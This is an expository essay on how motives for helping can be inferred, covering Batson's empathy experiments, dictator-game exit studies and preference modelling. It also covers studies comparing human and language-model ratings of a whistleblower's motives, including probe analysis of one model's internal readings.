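People do sometimes know why someone acted, because some evidence makes one motive far more likely than another. Suppose again, in the office example, that care and reputation are the only motives. Before an employee has given anything, the odds that she cares are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. A caring employee is 4.5 times as likely as a reputation-seeker to give anonymously (0.9 / 0.2), so if her bank statement shows an anonymous gift, the odds rise to 6.75 to 1. After anonymous gifts to three collections, they are about 137 to 1. Gifts at her desk, where both kinds of employee are equally likely to give, would leave the odds at 1.5 to 1 however many she made.

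Repetition helps only if each gift is a separate test. If she wrongly believes that the website publishes donors' names, three gifts are hardly better evidence than one. Repetition also can't distinguish between motives that would lead to the same behavior. A caring employee and a guilty one are equally likely to give anonymously, so the odds of care versus guilt stay the same however often she gives.

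Large sacrifices made in secret are good evidence that the motive was not reputation, because someone seeking a good reputation would be unlikely to make them where no one could see. Private records can be good evidence for or against a selfish motive. If a clerk tells a friend in a message that he reported a wallet only because the manager was checking the cameras, fear of being caught becomes a far more likely motive than kindness. Feinberg concedes that an egoist can always suggest a hidden selfish motive and commits no fallacy by doing so. But the possibility that people always deceive themselves about their motives is not evidence that they do, and a claim about all human motives would need a great deal of evidence.

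Courts assume that they can often establish a motive well enough to act on it. A judge may have to decide whether an employer dismissed a worker because she was pregnant or because she was often late. The judge can look at how the employer treated other people who were late, and read emails that managers wrote before they expected a dispute. These two specific reasons predict different evidence, and in a civil case the judge only has to decide which is more likely. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the employer ultimately wanted profit, a quiet life or pleasure. The law can also handle mixed motives by defining what must be proved. In the United States, an employer can break federal employment law if a worker's sex was one motivating factor in the decision, even if there were others.

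A researcher who asks a language model why a stranger returned a wallet usually has much less evidence than a judge, and may have to accept a range of answers. In the office, if guilt counts as selfish, the selfish share of the online donors lies between 13 per cent (if nobody gave out of guilt) and 100 per cent (if nobody cared). A model's estimate of 5 per cent would therefore be too charitable, but no estimate could be ruled out as too cynical, because the count sets only a minimum. To find a maximum, the researcher needs a situation in which people who care and people who fear guilt would behave differently.

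## Experiments that separate motives by changing the situation

Someone who cares about a sick colleague and someone who dreads feeling guilty may both give to an anonymous collection. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to predict what each would do if a reward, an audience or a way out were added or removed, and then make one of those changes.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain the method with a story about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, who has money. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Her earlier behaviour fitted both explanations, but the tickets let her get to the concert without Frank, so inviting John showed that she had been after the concert. Frank could draw this conclusion only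 because he had already thought of the concert as a possible motive.

### Easy and difficult escape

Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that people who feel empathy (sympathy, compassion or tenderness) for someone in need want to relieve that need for its own sake. People who feel little empathy may still help, but for selfish reasons.

The most popular selfish explanation of why empathy leads to helping is that watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and helping stops the unpleasantness. Leaving also stops it, but does nothing for the sufferer. Making it easy to leave should therefore reduce helping if people want to relieve their own discomfort, but not if they want the other person's suffering to end.

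Batson and four colleagues published an experiment in 1981 in which 44 female students watched a young woman called Elaine react badly to what they believed were electric shocks. The researchers varied empathy by showing each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were much like the student's own or very different. They varied how easily students could escape watching Elaine by telling some that they would watch only the first two rounds of shocks, and others that they would watch every round. After the second round, the experimenter asked whether the student would take Elaine's place.

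| | Offered to take the shocks, easy escape (%) | Offered to take the shocks, difficult escape (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18 | 64 |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91 | 82 |

If empathy made people help only because it felt unpleasant, the easy exit should have reduced helping in both rows. It reduced helping by 46 percentage points among students who had little in common with Elaine, but not among those who resembled her. Each cell contains only 11 students, so one student changes the rate by 9 points and the small rise in the second row means little. The pattern is more convincing because Batson and Shaw count more than half a dozen experiments of this design, and in all of them an easy exit reduced helping only among people who felt more distress than empathy.

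A researcher could use these figures to check a model's account of why the students helped. Among low-empathy students, roughly 46 of every 64 offers to help when escape was difficult depended on the lack of an easy exit. A model that attributed those offers to a wish to stop watching would be right about most of them. The same explanation would be wrong for the high-empathy students, even though they made the same offer to the same woman.

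An egoist can reply that a student who feels for Elaine will keep picturing her after leaving the room, so leaving doesn't end the distress. Eric Stocks and two colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe they would soon forget the person in need, and those with high empathy still helped.

### Guilt, praise and sadness

Being able to leave the room does not free people from blame. They may have learned to expect extra blame, from others or from themselves, when they feel sympathy and do nothing. Batson and Shaw describe experiments that removed these two kinds of blame separately.

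In two studies, Jim Fultz and colleagues gave female students a chance to help a lonely young woman, and led some of them to believe that nobody would know if they declined. Among these students, those with more empathy still helped more in both studies. This is evidence that concern for reputation does not fully explain why they helped.

Guilt is harder to remove because people can still feel it after they leave, so Batson's team gave them excuses for not helping. In one study, students received a pledge form on which either five or two of the previous seven people had agreed to help. Fewer low-empathy students pledged when most others had refused, but high-empathy students pledged at a high rate in both cases.

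A further study measured effort, which is stronger evidence of motive than an offer to help, because people can make an offer for appearance's sake. Volunteers could take over another student's shocks only if they passed a qualifying task, and the experimenters told some of them that most people failed it. A volunteer who only wanted to avoid guilt could then offer to help, make a weak attempt and fail without blame. Low-empathy students performed worse when they believed the task was hard to pass, while high-empathy students performed better.

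People might also help for praise or pride in their own goodness. If so, they should be disappointed when the problem goes away without their help. Batson's team led students to expect that they could spare someone from shocks without giving anything up. Half the students then lost this opportunity by chance, and the threat of shocks also disappeared by chance for some victims in both groups. High-empathy students' moods improved more when the victim was safe, whether or not the students had helped.

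That result doesn't rule out the wish to share in the victim's relief, which Kyle Smith and colleagues called empathic joy. Batson and Shaw accept that this joy is just as great when someone else solves the problem. Smith's team proposed testing whether people help only when they expect to hear the outcome, as they should if empathic joy is their motive. Batson's group later found that high-empathy students helped at least as often when they expected no news.

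Robert Cialdini, one of Batson's main critics, proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. If so, they should help less when something else improves their mood. In 1987 his team reported that high-empathy students helped less after receiving unexpected praise or money. Batson's group then told students they would soon watch a cheerful film, and this did not reduce helping among those with high empathy. One possible reason the results conflict is that an unexpected payment also distracts people from the victim, which would reduce their empathy as well as their sadness.

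In 1997 Cialdini and four colleagues raised a different objection. The conditions that produce empathy, such as similarity or friendship, may also make people feel that the other person is partly themselves. When the researchers controlled for this sense of oneness, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help. Their participants mostly imagined what they would do for a stranger or a friend, which is weaker evidence than an offer to take shocks. But the objection still applies to the Elaine experiment, because a questionnaire that makes her seem similar may increase oneness as well as empathy.

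Altruism explains the results of these experiments better than egoism does, though they don't prove it. The altruism hypothesis predicted the whole pattern in advance with a single motive. Each experiment removes only one selfish motive, so an egoist could still say that guilt explains the helping in the escape experiments and that the hope of shared joy explains it in the guilt experiments. No single result refutes this, but it requires a different motive to take over each time, and to do so mainly in people with high empathy. The participants were mostly American students facing a staged emergency, and much of the evidence comes from Batson's own group.

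### Paying a dollar to leave quietly

Some people help when asked but would rather not be asked. In a 1973 study by Samuel Gaertner, a Black caller pretended to have dialled a wrong number with his last coin and asked for help getting a tow truck. White liberals were more likely than white conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, added a similar exit option to the dictator game. Students in the dictator's role decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous student in the same room. After they had decided, the experimenters offered them the option to take $9 and leave instead. If they took it, the other student would get nothing and would never learn that there had been a game.

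A dictator who cares only about money should refuse the $9 exit, because they can keep the whole $10, and so should one who cares about the other student, because they could keep $9 and give away $1. The exit appeals only to a dictator who cares what the recipient knows.

Someone might also take it to escape responsibility, because they dislike having to choose, or because they assume the experimenters want them to. To test these reasons, Dana and colleagues ran a private version in which the recipient never learned about the game, whatever the dictator did. Any gift arrived with a note describing it as an additional payment for taking part. All three reasons apply just as much in the private version, but concern about what the recipient knows does not.

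| | Dictators | Planned to give something | Took the $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, recipient would know | 40 | 27 | 11 |
| Study 2, recipient would know | 21 | 16 | 9 |
| Study 2, recipient would never know | 24 | 13 | 1 |

Across the two ordinary versions, 17 of the 43 dictators who had planned a gift (40 per cent) withdrew it when they could leave quietly. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 25 to 54 per cent. Without that option, their gifts would have looked like any others in a count of giving.

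Dana and colleagues offer a formula for such people:

U = X − m − a × |μ − m|

Here U is the dictator's satisfaction, X is the money available, m is the gift, μ is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and a measures how much the dictator minds falling short of it. Suppose X is $10 and μ is $5. Giving $5 yields a U of 5, giving nothing yields 10 − 5a, and leaving yields 9, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects no gift. If there is no exit, a dictator with a above 1 therefore gives $5, and one with a between 0.2 and 1 keeps everything. The second dictator would still pay $1 to leave without the recipient knowing.

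The formula also implies that anyone who gives more than $1 purely to meet expectations should prefer the exit. Yet 26 of the 43 givers stayed, and their gifts averaged about $3.60. In the private version, 13 of 24 dictators planned a gift that the recipient could never trace to them, and none of the 13 withdrew it. So meeting the recipient's expectations can't be the only motive for giving.

Neither result proves that those dictators cared about the recipient. The experimenters could still see what each person chose, and people can feel guilty even if the recipient never knows what they did. A quiet exit isn't always selfish, either. Of the 18 dictators who had planned to give nothing in the ordinary versions, three paid a dollar to leave, perhaps to spare the other student a disappointment.

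### Estimating several motives from 300 choices

Batson's and Dana's teams tested one motive at a time. In *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) instead tried to estimate how strongly several motives influenced the same person.

Participants saw how one player had divided 100 tokens with another, for example 88 to 12. They had 50 tokens of their own and could accept or refuse an offer, such as spending 20 tokens to give the poorer player 60, or spending 20 to take 60 from the richer one. The researchers varied how unequal the division was, how many tokens it took to intervene, how much the other player gained or lost per token spent, and whether the offer was to help or to punish. Each participant faced all 100 resulting situations three times.

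The variation matters because motives that predict the same choice for one offer predict different choices for another. The table shows what happens when a participant spends 20 tokens after an 88–12 split.

| Change in | Helping the poorer player | Punishing the richer player |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own tokens | −20 | −20 |
| Gap between the two players | −60 | −60 |
| The two players' combined tokens | +60 | −60 |

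Let γ be the weight a participant puts on closing the gap and ω the weight on the players' combined wealth. Leaving out the other motives, the gain in satisfaction from accepting is

- −20 + 60γ + 60ω for helping
- −20 + 60γ − 60ω for punishing

A participant with γ = 0.4 and ω = 0 gains 4 from either helping or punishing. One with γ = 0 and ω = 0.4 also gains 4 from helping but loses 44 from punishing. They make the same decision about helping, so only the offer to punish distinguishes them.

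The model converts a gain into a probability of accepting:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × gain))

The number λ measures how consistently the person follows the gain. When λ is 0.1, the person accepts about 60 per cent of the time for a gain of 4 and about 1 per cent of the time for a loss of 44. For each participant, a computer searches for the weights that make their 300 answers most probable.

The full model contains self-interest and seven other terms: the two above, a dislike of having less than others, a dislike of having more, a preference for leaving the victim better off than the offender, and two tendencies to disregard inequality as intervening becomes more expensive. Wu and colleagues compared this model with simpler ones, penalizing each added term, and it fitted best among both 157 students in Beijing and 1,258 students from more than 60 countries. In Beijing, 35 per cent of participants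 intervened often, especially against large inequalities; 18 per cent mostly helped whatever the cost; and 47 per cent seldom intervened unless it was cheap. Online, about 39 per cent followed a simple rule or seemed to answer at random, and the full model did not describe them well.

The estimates depend on people weighing the motives roughly as the formulas specify, keeping the same weights throughout the session, and having no important motives that the list omits. Wu and colleagues left out reputation because the players were anonymous, but they acknowledge that it probably matters in ordinary life. They also deceived participants, because a computer program had produced the divisions. Only four of the 157 participants in Beijing voiced doubts that the players were real.

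In the model, a motive is a weight on who ends up with how many tokens. A large γ shows that a person's choices depend on the gap between the players, but not whether the person wants the victim to be better off or wants to feel like a fair person. A model of this kind also can't explain the quiet exit, because no ordinary preference about the division of money ranks $9 for oneself and nothing for the other student above both a $10/$0 split and a $9/$1 split.

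### How strong people think self-interest is

The same kind of experiment can test beliefs about motives. A person who thinks others act mainly out of self-interest should expect them to behave very differently when the reward changes.

Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner compared such expectations with people's responses in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998). In one study, students said whether they would give blood, either for nothing or for $15, and predicted how many of their peers would agree. Just over 60 per cent were willing to give for nothing and just over 70 per cent for $15. They predicted that about a third of their peers would give for nothing and just over 60 per cent for $15. The students expected payment to add roughly 30 percentage points, but it added roughly 10.

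In other studies in the series, participants overestimated how much a person's opinion on a policy would depend on whether that person's group stood to gain from it. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) describe the general finding as a discrepancy between the actual and the assumed power of self-interest.

The blood study is limited as a test of behaviour because nobody counted donations. People may understate how much $15 would sway them, or say they would give blood and then not do so. Later research by Tyler and colleagues gives some reason to doubt such statements, because it suggests that people can misjudge how much material gain will matter to them. In four studies, people chose between procedures based on the material outcome they expected, but afterwards judged the procedure by how well they had been treated.

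Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, studied expectations about bias instead of payment. Married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players divided the responsibility for good and bad things that they had brought about together. They also predicted how the others would divide it. If people claim responsibility in order to look good, they should claim more of the successes than of the failures. A researcher can measure this without knowing who did what:

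self-serving tilt = share claimed of good outcomes − share claimed of bad outcomes

Suppose a wife claims 60 per cent of the responsibility for the good dinners she and her husband have and 55 per cent for their arguments, a tilt of 5 points. If her husband predicted 70 and 35 per cent, he expected a tilt of 35 points and was 30 points too cynical.

Kruger and Gilovich found that people expected others to make more self-serving claims than they did. Spouses tended to claim too much responsibility, but they did so for bad things as well as good. A wish to look good would not produce that pattern, though remembering one's own actions better than a spouse's could. The couples had noticed a real bias but attributed it to the wrong cause. Counting exaggerated claims would not have revealed this mistake.

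Miller later argued that the belief in self-interest can shape behaviour. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) discusses his idea that a widely accepted but pseudo-scientific folk theory has become a norm, so that people feel they ought to act selfishly. Some of Dana's participants fit this description, saying in interviews afterwards that keeping all $10 was what one ought to do and what others expected. If such a norm affects how people respond to payment, their measured response to money partly reflects what they think is normal, and it may differ between populations.

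### Turning a motive claim into a forecast

A researcher can put the same question to a language model. The method is to choose an experiment that removed a payment, an audience or a risk of detection, ask the model how many people helped with and without it, and compare the predicted fall with the observed one:

error in the fall = predicted fall in helping − observed fall in helping

A positive error is cynical because the model overestimates how much good behaviour depends on the incentive. This error equals the signed error in predicting refusal to help without the incentive, minus the signed error with it. In the blood study, students overestimated refusal by about 30 points without payment and about 10 points with it. They were therefore cynical about the level of helping in both conditions, and also about the effect of payment, which they overestimated by about 20 points.

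Dana's private game can be used to test how much a model thinks giving depends on the recipient knowing about the game. The researcher describes both versions to the model and asks what percentage of dictators planned to give at least $1 in each. In the second study, 76 per cent planned to when the recipient would know and 54 per cent when the recipient would not, a fall of 22 points. A model that answers 70 and 20 per cent predicts a fall of 50 points, so its error is +28 points.

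However, only 45 dictators took part in that comparison. Given sampling error alone, the true fall could be anywhere from about −5 to 49 points, so a prediction of 40 would not be clearly wrong. The Elaine experiment is smaller still. Wu and colleagues' task provides much more data, since over 1,400 people each made decisions at five levels of cost. A model could forecast how many would help at 10 tokens and at 50, and a prediction that helping falls sharply as the cost rises would be cynical if the real decline was gentler.

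The motive in question should determine which incentive the experiment changes. Removing the audience tests a claim about reputation, and removing payment tests one about money. Testing fear of punishment requires changing only the risk of detection, which is difficult because a hidden camera that people know about is also an audience. An experiment in which the incentive mattered a great deal, such as the low-empathy half of the Elaine study, is also worth including, because otherwise a model that always predicts a small fall would score well even if it couldn't predict when people are selfish.

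A correct forecast of the fall shows only that the model can predict how much a group responds to one incentive. If giving falls by 22 points without an audience, the people who still give may be acting out of guilt, habit or care, and the forecast doesn't distinguish between these motives. The result can't show that the model is right about why a particular person gave, and it rules out only the motives that the experimenters thought to remove.

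No published study appears to have scored a language model's forecasts in this way. GPT-4 has forecast dictator games with and without the option to take money, which comes fairly close, but those experiments changed what people could do rather than what they stood to gain by being kind. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had a model predict experimental effects, which is the right form of forecast, but their overall correlation covers experiments on many subjects and would remain high if the model exaggerated every effect of self-interest by half. Someone with access to the individual predictions could pick out the experiments that changed a payment, a personal stake or an audience, and check whether the model's errors on them were mostly positive.

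## Ratings of motive by people and by language models

Users are more likely to ask a language model why one person did something than to ask it to forecast how a group's helping changes when no one is watching. Psychologists study judgements of motive by describing an act, listing several possible motives and asking people how strongly each one applied. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and compare the answers. The average human rating serves as the benchmark, although it reflects only the raters' opinions about the person described.

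Two studies from 2026 compare how people and language models rate a whistleblower's motive. Reporting a colleague's fraud can look like duty, betrayal or a bid for attention, so people can easily disagree about the motive.

### What people make of a whistleblower

Both studies take their human ratings from experiments by the psychologist Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues. German participants imagined being physicians at a hospital where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, bills the health insurer for services that patients never received. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer tells nobody or reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

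Participants then rated 12 statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements covered each of four motives: duty (such as wanting to do the right thing), concern for others (wanting to help them), self-interest (wanting to gain an advantage) and intent to harm (wanting to humiliate others or make them look bad). Participants also rated Dr Bauer on 16 character traits, including honesty, kindness and loyalty. The table gives the average ratings from the larger of two groups, which had 742 people.

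| What Dr Bauer did | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm | Moral character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told nobody | 2.33 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 1.88 | 2.64 |
| Told the hospital | 5.09 | 3.42 | 2.56 | 2.13 | 4.07 |
| Told the authorities | 4.86 | 3.16 | 2.67 | 2.29 | 3.87 |
| Told a newspaper | 3.49 | 2.66 | 3.68 | 3.74 | 2.83 |

People thought well of a physician who reported the fraud to the hospital or the authorities, and mostly attributed the report to duty. They were much more suspicious of a physician who went to the press, rating self-interest and intent to harm slightly above the middle of the scale.

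Surprisingly, participants gave a silent Dr Bauer as much credit for concern for others as one who told the authorities. This may be because the statements don't specify who the "others" are. Silence helps Dr Schmitt, and a report helps the insurer and perhaps the patients. The statements about harm are ambiguous too. A newspaper story is bound to make Dr Schmitt look bad, and some participants may have assumed that Dr Bauer wanted this because it was foreseeable.

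### Five models and two groups of people

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave the same story and statements to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. They collected 200 sets of ratings from each model for each ending, and told the model each time to answer as a German of a given age and gender. They did this twice, to match two human groups. The 125 people in one group read a version in which the fraud had recently happened in their own team, while the 742 in the other read a version in which they heard about it some time later.

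On average, the models rated concern for others 1.13 points higher than the smaller group did, and duty 0.70 points higher. They rated self-interest 0.91 points lower and intent to harm 1.07 points lower. These averages include the silent physician, and the gaps differ greatly among the four endings. The next table shows the average of the five models minus the human average.

| What Dr Bauer did | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm |
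|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told nobody | +0.40 | −0.47 | −0.33 | −0.57 |
| Told the hospital | +0.23 | +1.70 | −0.69 | −0.73 |
| Told the authorities | +0.83 | +1.52 | −1.22 | −1.19 |
| Told a newspaper | +1.46 | +1.78 | −1.44 | −1.77 |

The models rated motives more charitably than people did mainly for the physician who reports, and the difference was largest where people were most suspicious. On average, they gave the silent physician less credit than people did for concern for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b also rated the silent physician's self-interest at 4.6 to 4.8, well above either human group. These two models seem to infer good motives from a good act and selfish motives from a bad one more strongly than people do. Llama 3.1 8B gave everyone more favourable ratings, and rated the silent physician's duty at 4.88, compared with 2.37 from the smaller human group.

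Ratings of moral character alone would not have shown most of this. Like people, most of the models rated the physician higher for reporting than for staying silent, and highest for reporting to the hospital or the authorities. Across the four endings, human and model ratings of character had correlations between 0.75 and 0.95. But a correlation over four points can be high even if one important comparison is wrong. Llama's correlation was 0.92 for the smaller group, although it rated the silent physician and the one who told a newspaper almost equally, at 4.09 and 4.08.

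Another common index of similarity was even less informative, because it is high for almost any two sets of ratings between 1 and 6. The models scored between 0.943 and 0.956 for agreement with the smaller group, where 1 is a perfect match, but a rater who answered 3.5 to everything would have scored 0.964. Wu and Dreher left the index out of their main analysis for this reason.

The models also differed from people in how they connected motives with character. People who thought Dr Bauer wanted to harm someone tended to rate Dr Bauer's character lower, even when the ending and the other motive ratings were the same. This link was weaker in four of the five models. The difference is hard to interpret because the models' ratings bunched near the top of the scale. Gemini gave the maximum for duty every time Dr Bauer told the hospital or the authorities, so its duty ratings in those cases can't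 correlate with its character ratings.

Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analysis, and they tested only one story in English. They don't know why the models are more charitable. The cause might be the training text, later training, or the way a model uses a six-point scale. Scale use could explain some of the excess but not the whole pattern. Human ratings of concern for others stayed level when Dr Bauer reported the fraud, while every model's rose, and shifting or stretching a model's scale would not remove that difference.

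### Looking inside one model

Wu and Shi found much the same profile in four newer models from Anthropic: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, these models rated concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, self-interest 0.10 to 1.46 points lower and intent to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. Their ratings of duty were close to people's unless Dr Bauer went to a newspaper, when they were 0.47 to 1.21 points higher. The pattern is therefore not confined to older models, though in some cases the gap is very small. (Anthropic funded part of Wu's research. Wu and Shi report that the company had no role in the study.)

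The model might give a low rating for intent to harm because it registers little hostility in the story, or because it registers hostility but has learned in training not to mention it. The rating would be the same either way, so Wu and Shi looked inside a smaller model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, whose internal calculations are open to researchers.

Gemma turns text into long lists of numbers, which change from one layer of the model to the next until it produces an answer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, used to detect some property of the text. To train probes for the four motives, the researchers wrote 70 short stories about everyday events, such as telling a coach or landlord about something. Each story had four versions that were identical except for a sentence stating why the person acted, so a probe had to rely on the motive to tell them apart.

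The researchers then gave Gemma the story about Dr Bauer and one of the 12 statements. At the point where it was about to answer, they recorded the probe's reading and the rating Gemma was going to give. To compare the two, they put both on the same scale:

index = (value for Dr Bauer − value for the opposite motive) / (value for the stated motive − value for the opposite motive)

The two reference values are averages from the everyday stories. The index is 1 when the value for Dr Bauer equals the average for stories that state the motive, and 0 when it equals the average for stories that state the opposite motive. The researchers treated duty as the opposite of intent to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. For example, if Gemma's average rating of duty were 5 for stories that state duty and 2 for stories that state intent to harm, a rating of 5.5 for Dr Bauer would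 give an index of (5.5 − 2) / (5 − 2), or about 1.17.

| Motive | Told the hospital: internal | Told the hospital: rating | Told the authorities: internal | Told the authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's low ratings for the two bad motives roughly matched the internal readings, so there is little sign of a darker interpretation that its answers leave out. Its ratings for the two good motives were much higher than the internal readings. Gemma rated duty higher in the original story about Dr Bauer, which doesn't say why Dr Bauer acted, than in everyday stories that explicitly give duty as the motive. The researchers registered the competing explanations and their method of deciding between them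 before they ran the final test.

A probe that could not detect hostility would also have given a low reading, so Wu and Shi tested the probe by adding sentences to the story. A sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt raised the internal index for intent to harm to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment raised the index by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

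The check worked less well for self-interest. A sentence that made Dr Bauer and Dr Schmitt rivals for a position raised the rating by 0.50 but the internal index by only 0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.32. Gemma evidently used the rivalry in its answer, but the probe barely detected it. The low internal reading for self-interest is therefore weaker evidence than the low reading for intent to harm. Some suppression of hostility also remains possible, because the rating was 0.12 to 0.15 below the internal reading. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but both estimates lie at the edge of their intervals.

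Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's internal numbers directly to see whether its ratings would change. Pushing them towards the average for hostile stories raised its mean rating for intent to harm to the human level, and its rating for self-interest nearly to the human level. But the same change made Gemma overrate concern for others by 0.78 points, up from 0.53. Pushing the numbers away from duty had little effect until the push was large, and then the rating dropped steeply. No single change made Gemma's ratings match people's on all four motives.

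The researchers mention four limits. A linear probe may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated way. The comparison between the internal reading and the rating depends on which point on the scale counts as zero, though two other choices gave similar main results. The researchers wrote the everyday stories themselves, with help from language models. They looked inside only one fairly small model, so nobody knows whether the Claude models' ratings arise in the same way.

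This also leaves open whether training on human feedback made Gemma charitable, as Capraro and colleagues suspected it had done to GPT-4. Wu and Shi tested an earlier version of Gemma, not yet trained as an assistant, but its ratings varied too little for the planned comparison to be informative. The earlier version's internal reading for intent to harm was no higher than the finished model's, which does not support the idea that later training removed a more hostile interpretation.

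### Motives in the model's own words

A questionnaire that asks about hostility suggests a motive the rater might never have thought of. In an earlier experiment, Brotzeller and colleagues asked 201 people to explain in their own words why an insurance employee, Stephan (or Stephanie), acted as he did after learning that colleagues had given customers misleading advice. Wu and Shi gave Gemma the same story and had it complete a sentence about what Stephan wanted, 100 times for each ending. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then classified the answers without being told which came from people. The table gives the percentage of people's answers, then of Gemma's, that mention each motive.

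| What Stephan did | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told nobody | 2.1 / 2 | 53.2 / 13 | 80.9 / 100 | 8.5 / 0 |
| Told the company | 72.5 / 35 | 49.0 / 87 | 33.3 / 44 | 11.8 / 0 |
| Told the regulator | 74.1 / 35 | 53.7 / 19 | 25.9 / 4 | 9.3 / 0 |
| Told a newspaper | 44.9 / 25 | 34.7 / 34 | 28.6 / 5 | 16.3 / 1 |

People mentioned a wish to harm or take revenge in 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of their answers, and Gemma in 0 to 1 per cent. When the researchers added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to 55 to 93 per cent. With a sentence about Stephan moving an armchair, which gave him no motive, the figure was 0 to 7 per cent. So Gemma readily describes a hostile motive when the story provides a reason for one, but seldom does otherwise.

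No human participants saw the grudge sentence, so there is no benchmark for judging whether Gemma describes hostility correctly when it has a reason to. If people had mentioned hostility in half of their answers, Gemma would look very cynical for mentioning it in 93 per cent of its answers to the newspaper ending.

The free answers give much less support to the finding that Gemma exaggerates good motives. Gemma mentioned duty less often than people did whenever Stephan reported the problem, and mentioned concern for others more often than they did only when he told the company. This may be partly because people could write several reasons, whereas the researchers used only the first sentence of each of Gemma's completions. At most 58 per cent of Gemma's completions about the regulator mentioned any of the four motives, while people's answers often mentioned more than one.

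The completions also seem unstable. Adding the armchair to the story raised the share that mentioned duty from 35 to 72 per cent when Stephan told the company, but lowered it from 25 to 2 per cent when he told a newspaper. These changes are far too large to be chance variation in samples of 100. In the free-text results, only the absence of hostility is consistent enough to rely on, since it held for every ending in both versions without a grudge.

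When Stephan stayed silent, 53.2 per cent of people saw concern for others in his silence, which supports the idea that some of them were thinking about his colleagues. Only 13 per cent of Gemma's answers about this ending mentioned concern for others, and all of them mentioned self-interest, so they were less charitable than people's ratings.

### When a story has a right answer

Dr Bauer is fictional and the original story leaves the motive open, so a rating of 2 for intent to harm is no more correct than a rating of 4. A real whistleblower would have a real motive, even if the same report fitted several motives equally well.

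The versions that state a motive do have right answers. If a story says that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, a reader who denies it has misread the story. The everyday stories also have right answers. Three volunteers judged the motives in them, with the option to answer "cannot tell", and agreed with the intended motive 98 per cent of the time.

Gemma did not always do well on this easier task. In a preliminary check with one simulated respondent, it rated intent to harm at only 2.06 out of 6, where 2 means "disagree", although the newspaper story stated a hostile motive outright. In the main experiment, its ratings for stated hostility ranged from 52 to 102 per cent of the way up the scale set by the everyday stories. The probe's readings were 90 per cent or more, so the ratings seem not to have fully reflected the stated hostility.

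This is better evidence that Gemma can be too charitable than any gap between its ratings and people's, because the answer is in the text, but it is a small part of the study. A person might also reasonably agree that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt but not that Dr Bauer wanted to humiliate anyone, which would lower the average rating across the three statements.

Reading a stated motive correctly doesn't show that a model can infer an unstated one. Someone could recognise greed whenever a story mentions it and still see greed in every other story. Researchers should therefore report results separately for stories that state the motive and stories that don't.

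### How far to trust the human raters

If human raters see more selfishness in good acts than there is, a model that agrees with them will be too cynical. Suppose researchers somehow knew that the correct average self-interest rating for a group of real whistleblowers was 2 on the six-point scale. If people gave an average of 3 and a model gave 2, the model would be correct, although its rating was a point more charitable than theirs.

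There is some evidence that people lean towards self-interested explanations of behaviour. In *No good deed goes unquestioned*, Critcher and Dunning (2011) ran four studies of how people keep believing in the power of self-interest despite evidence against it. In one, participants who learned that a selfless behaviour was common tended to reinterpret it as more self-interested, rather than conclude that people were less selfish than they had thought. Participants did not look for selfless motives behind selfish acts in the same way.

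Two of the studies used Bayes' rule, the calculation that gave the selfish share of the office donors, to compare participants' judgements with what their own prior beliefs implied. For example, a rater might think that half of all physicians are mainly self-interested, and that 20 per cent of those would report a fraud, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Out of every 100 physicians, 10 self-interested ones and 30 others would then report it, so the rater should judge 25 per cent of those who report to be self-interested. Among those who stay silent, the share should be 67 per cent (40 out of 60).

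If the rater says that 45 per cent of the reporters and 67 per cent of the silent physicians are self-interested, the second figure matches what the rater's other beliefs imply, but the first is 20 points higher than they imply. Critcher and Dunning found this pattern in their participants, who saw more self-interest in apparently selfless acts than their own beliefs implied, but about as much as those beliefs implied in apparently selfish ones.

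This shows that people may judge good acts more harshly than their own beliefs justify. It doesn't prove that the participants were wrong about real motives, because their prior beliefs may have been too optimistic and the higher figure could, by luck, have been closer to the truth.

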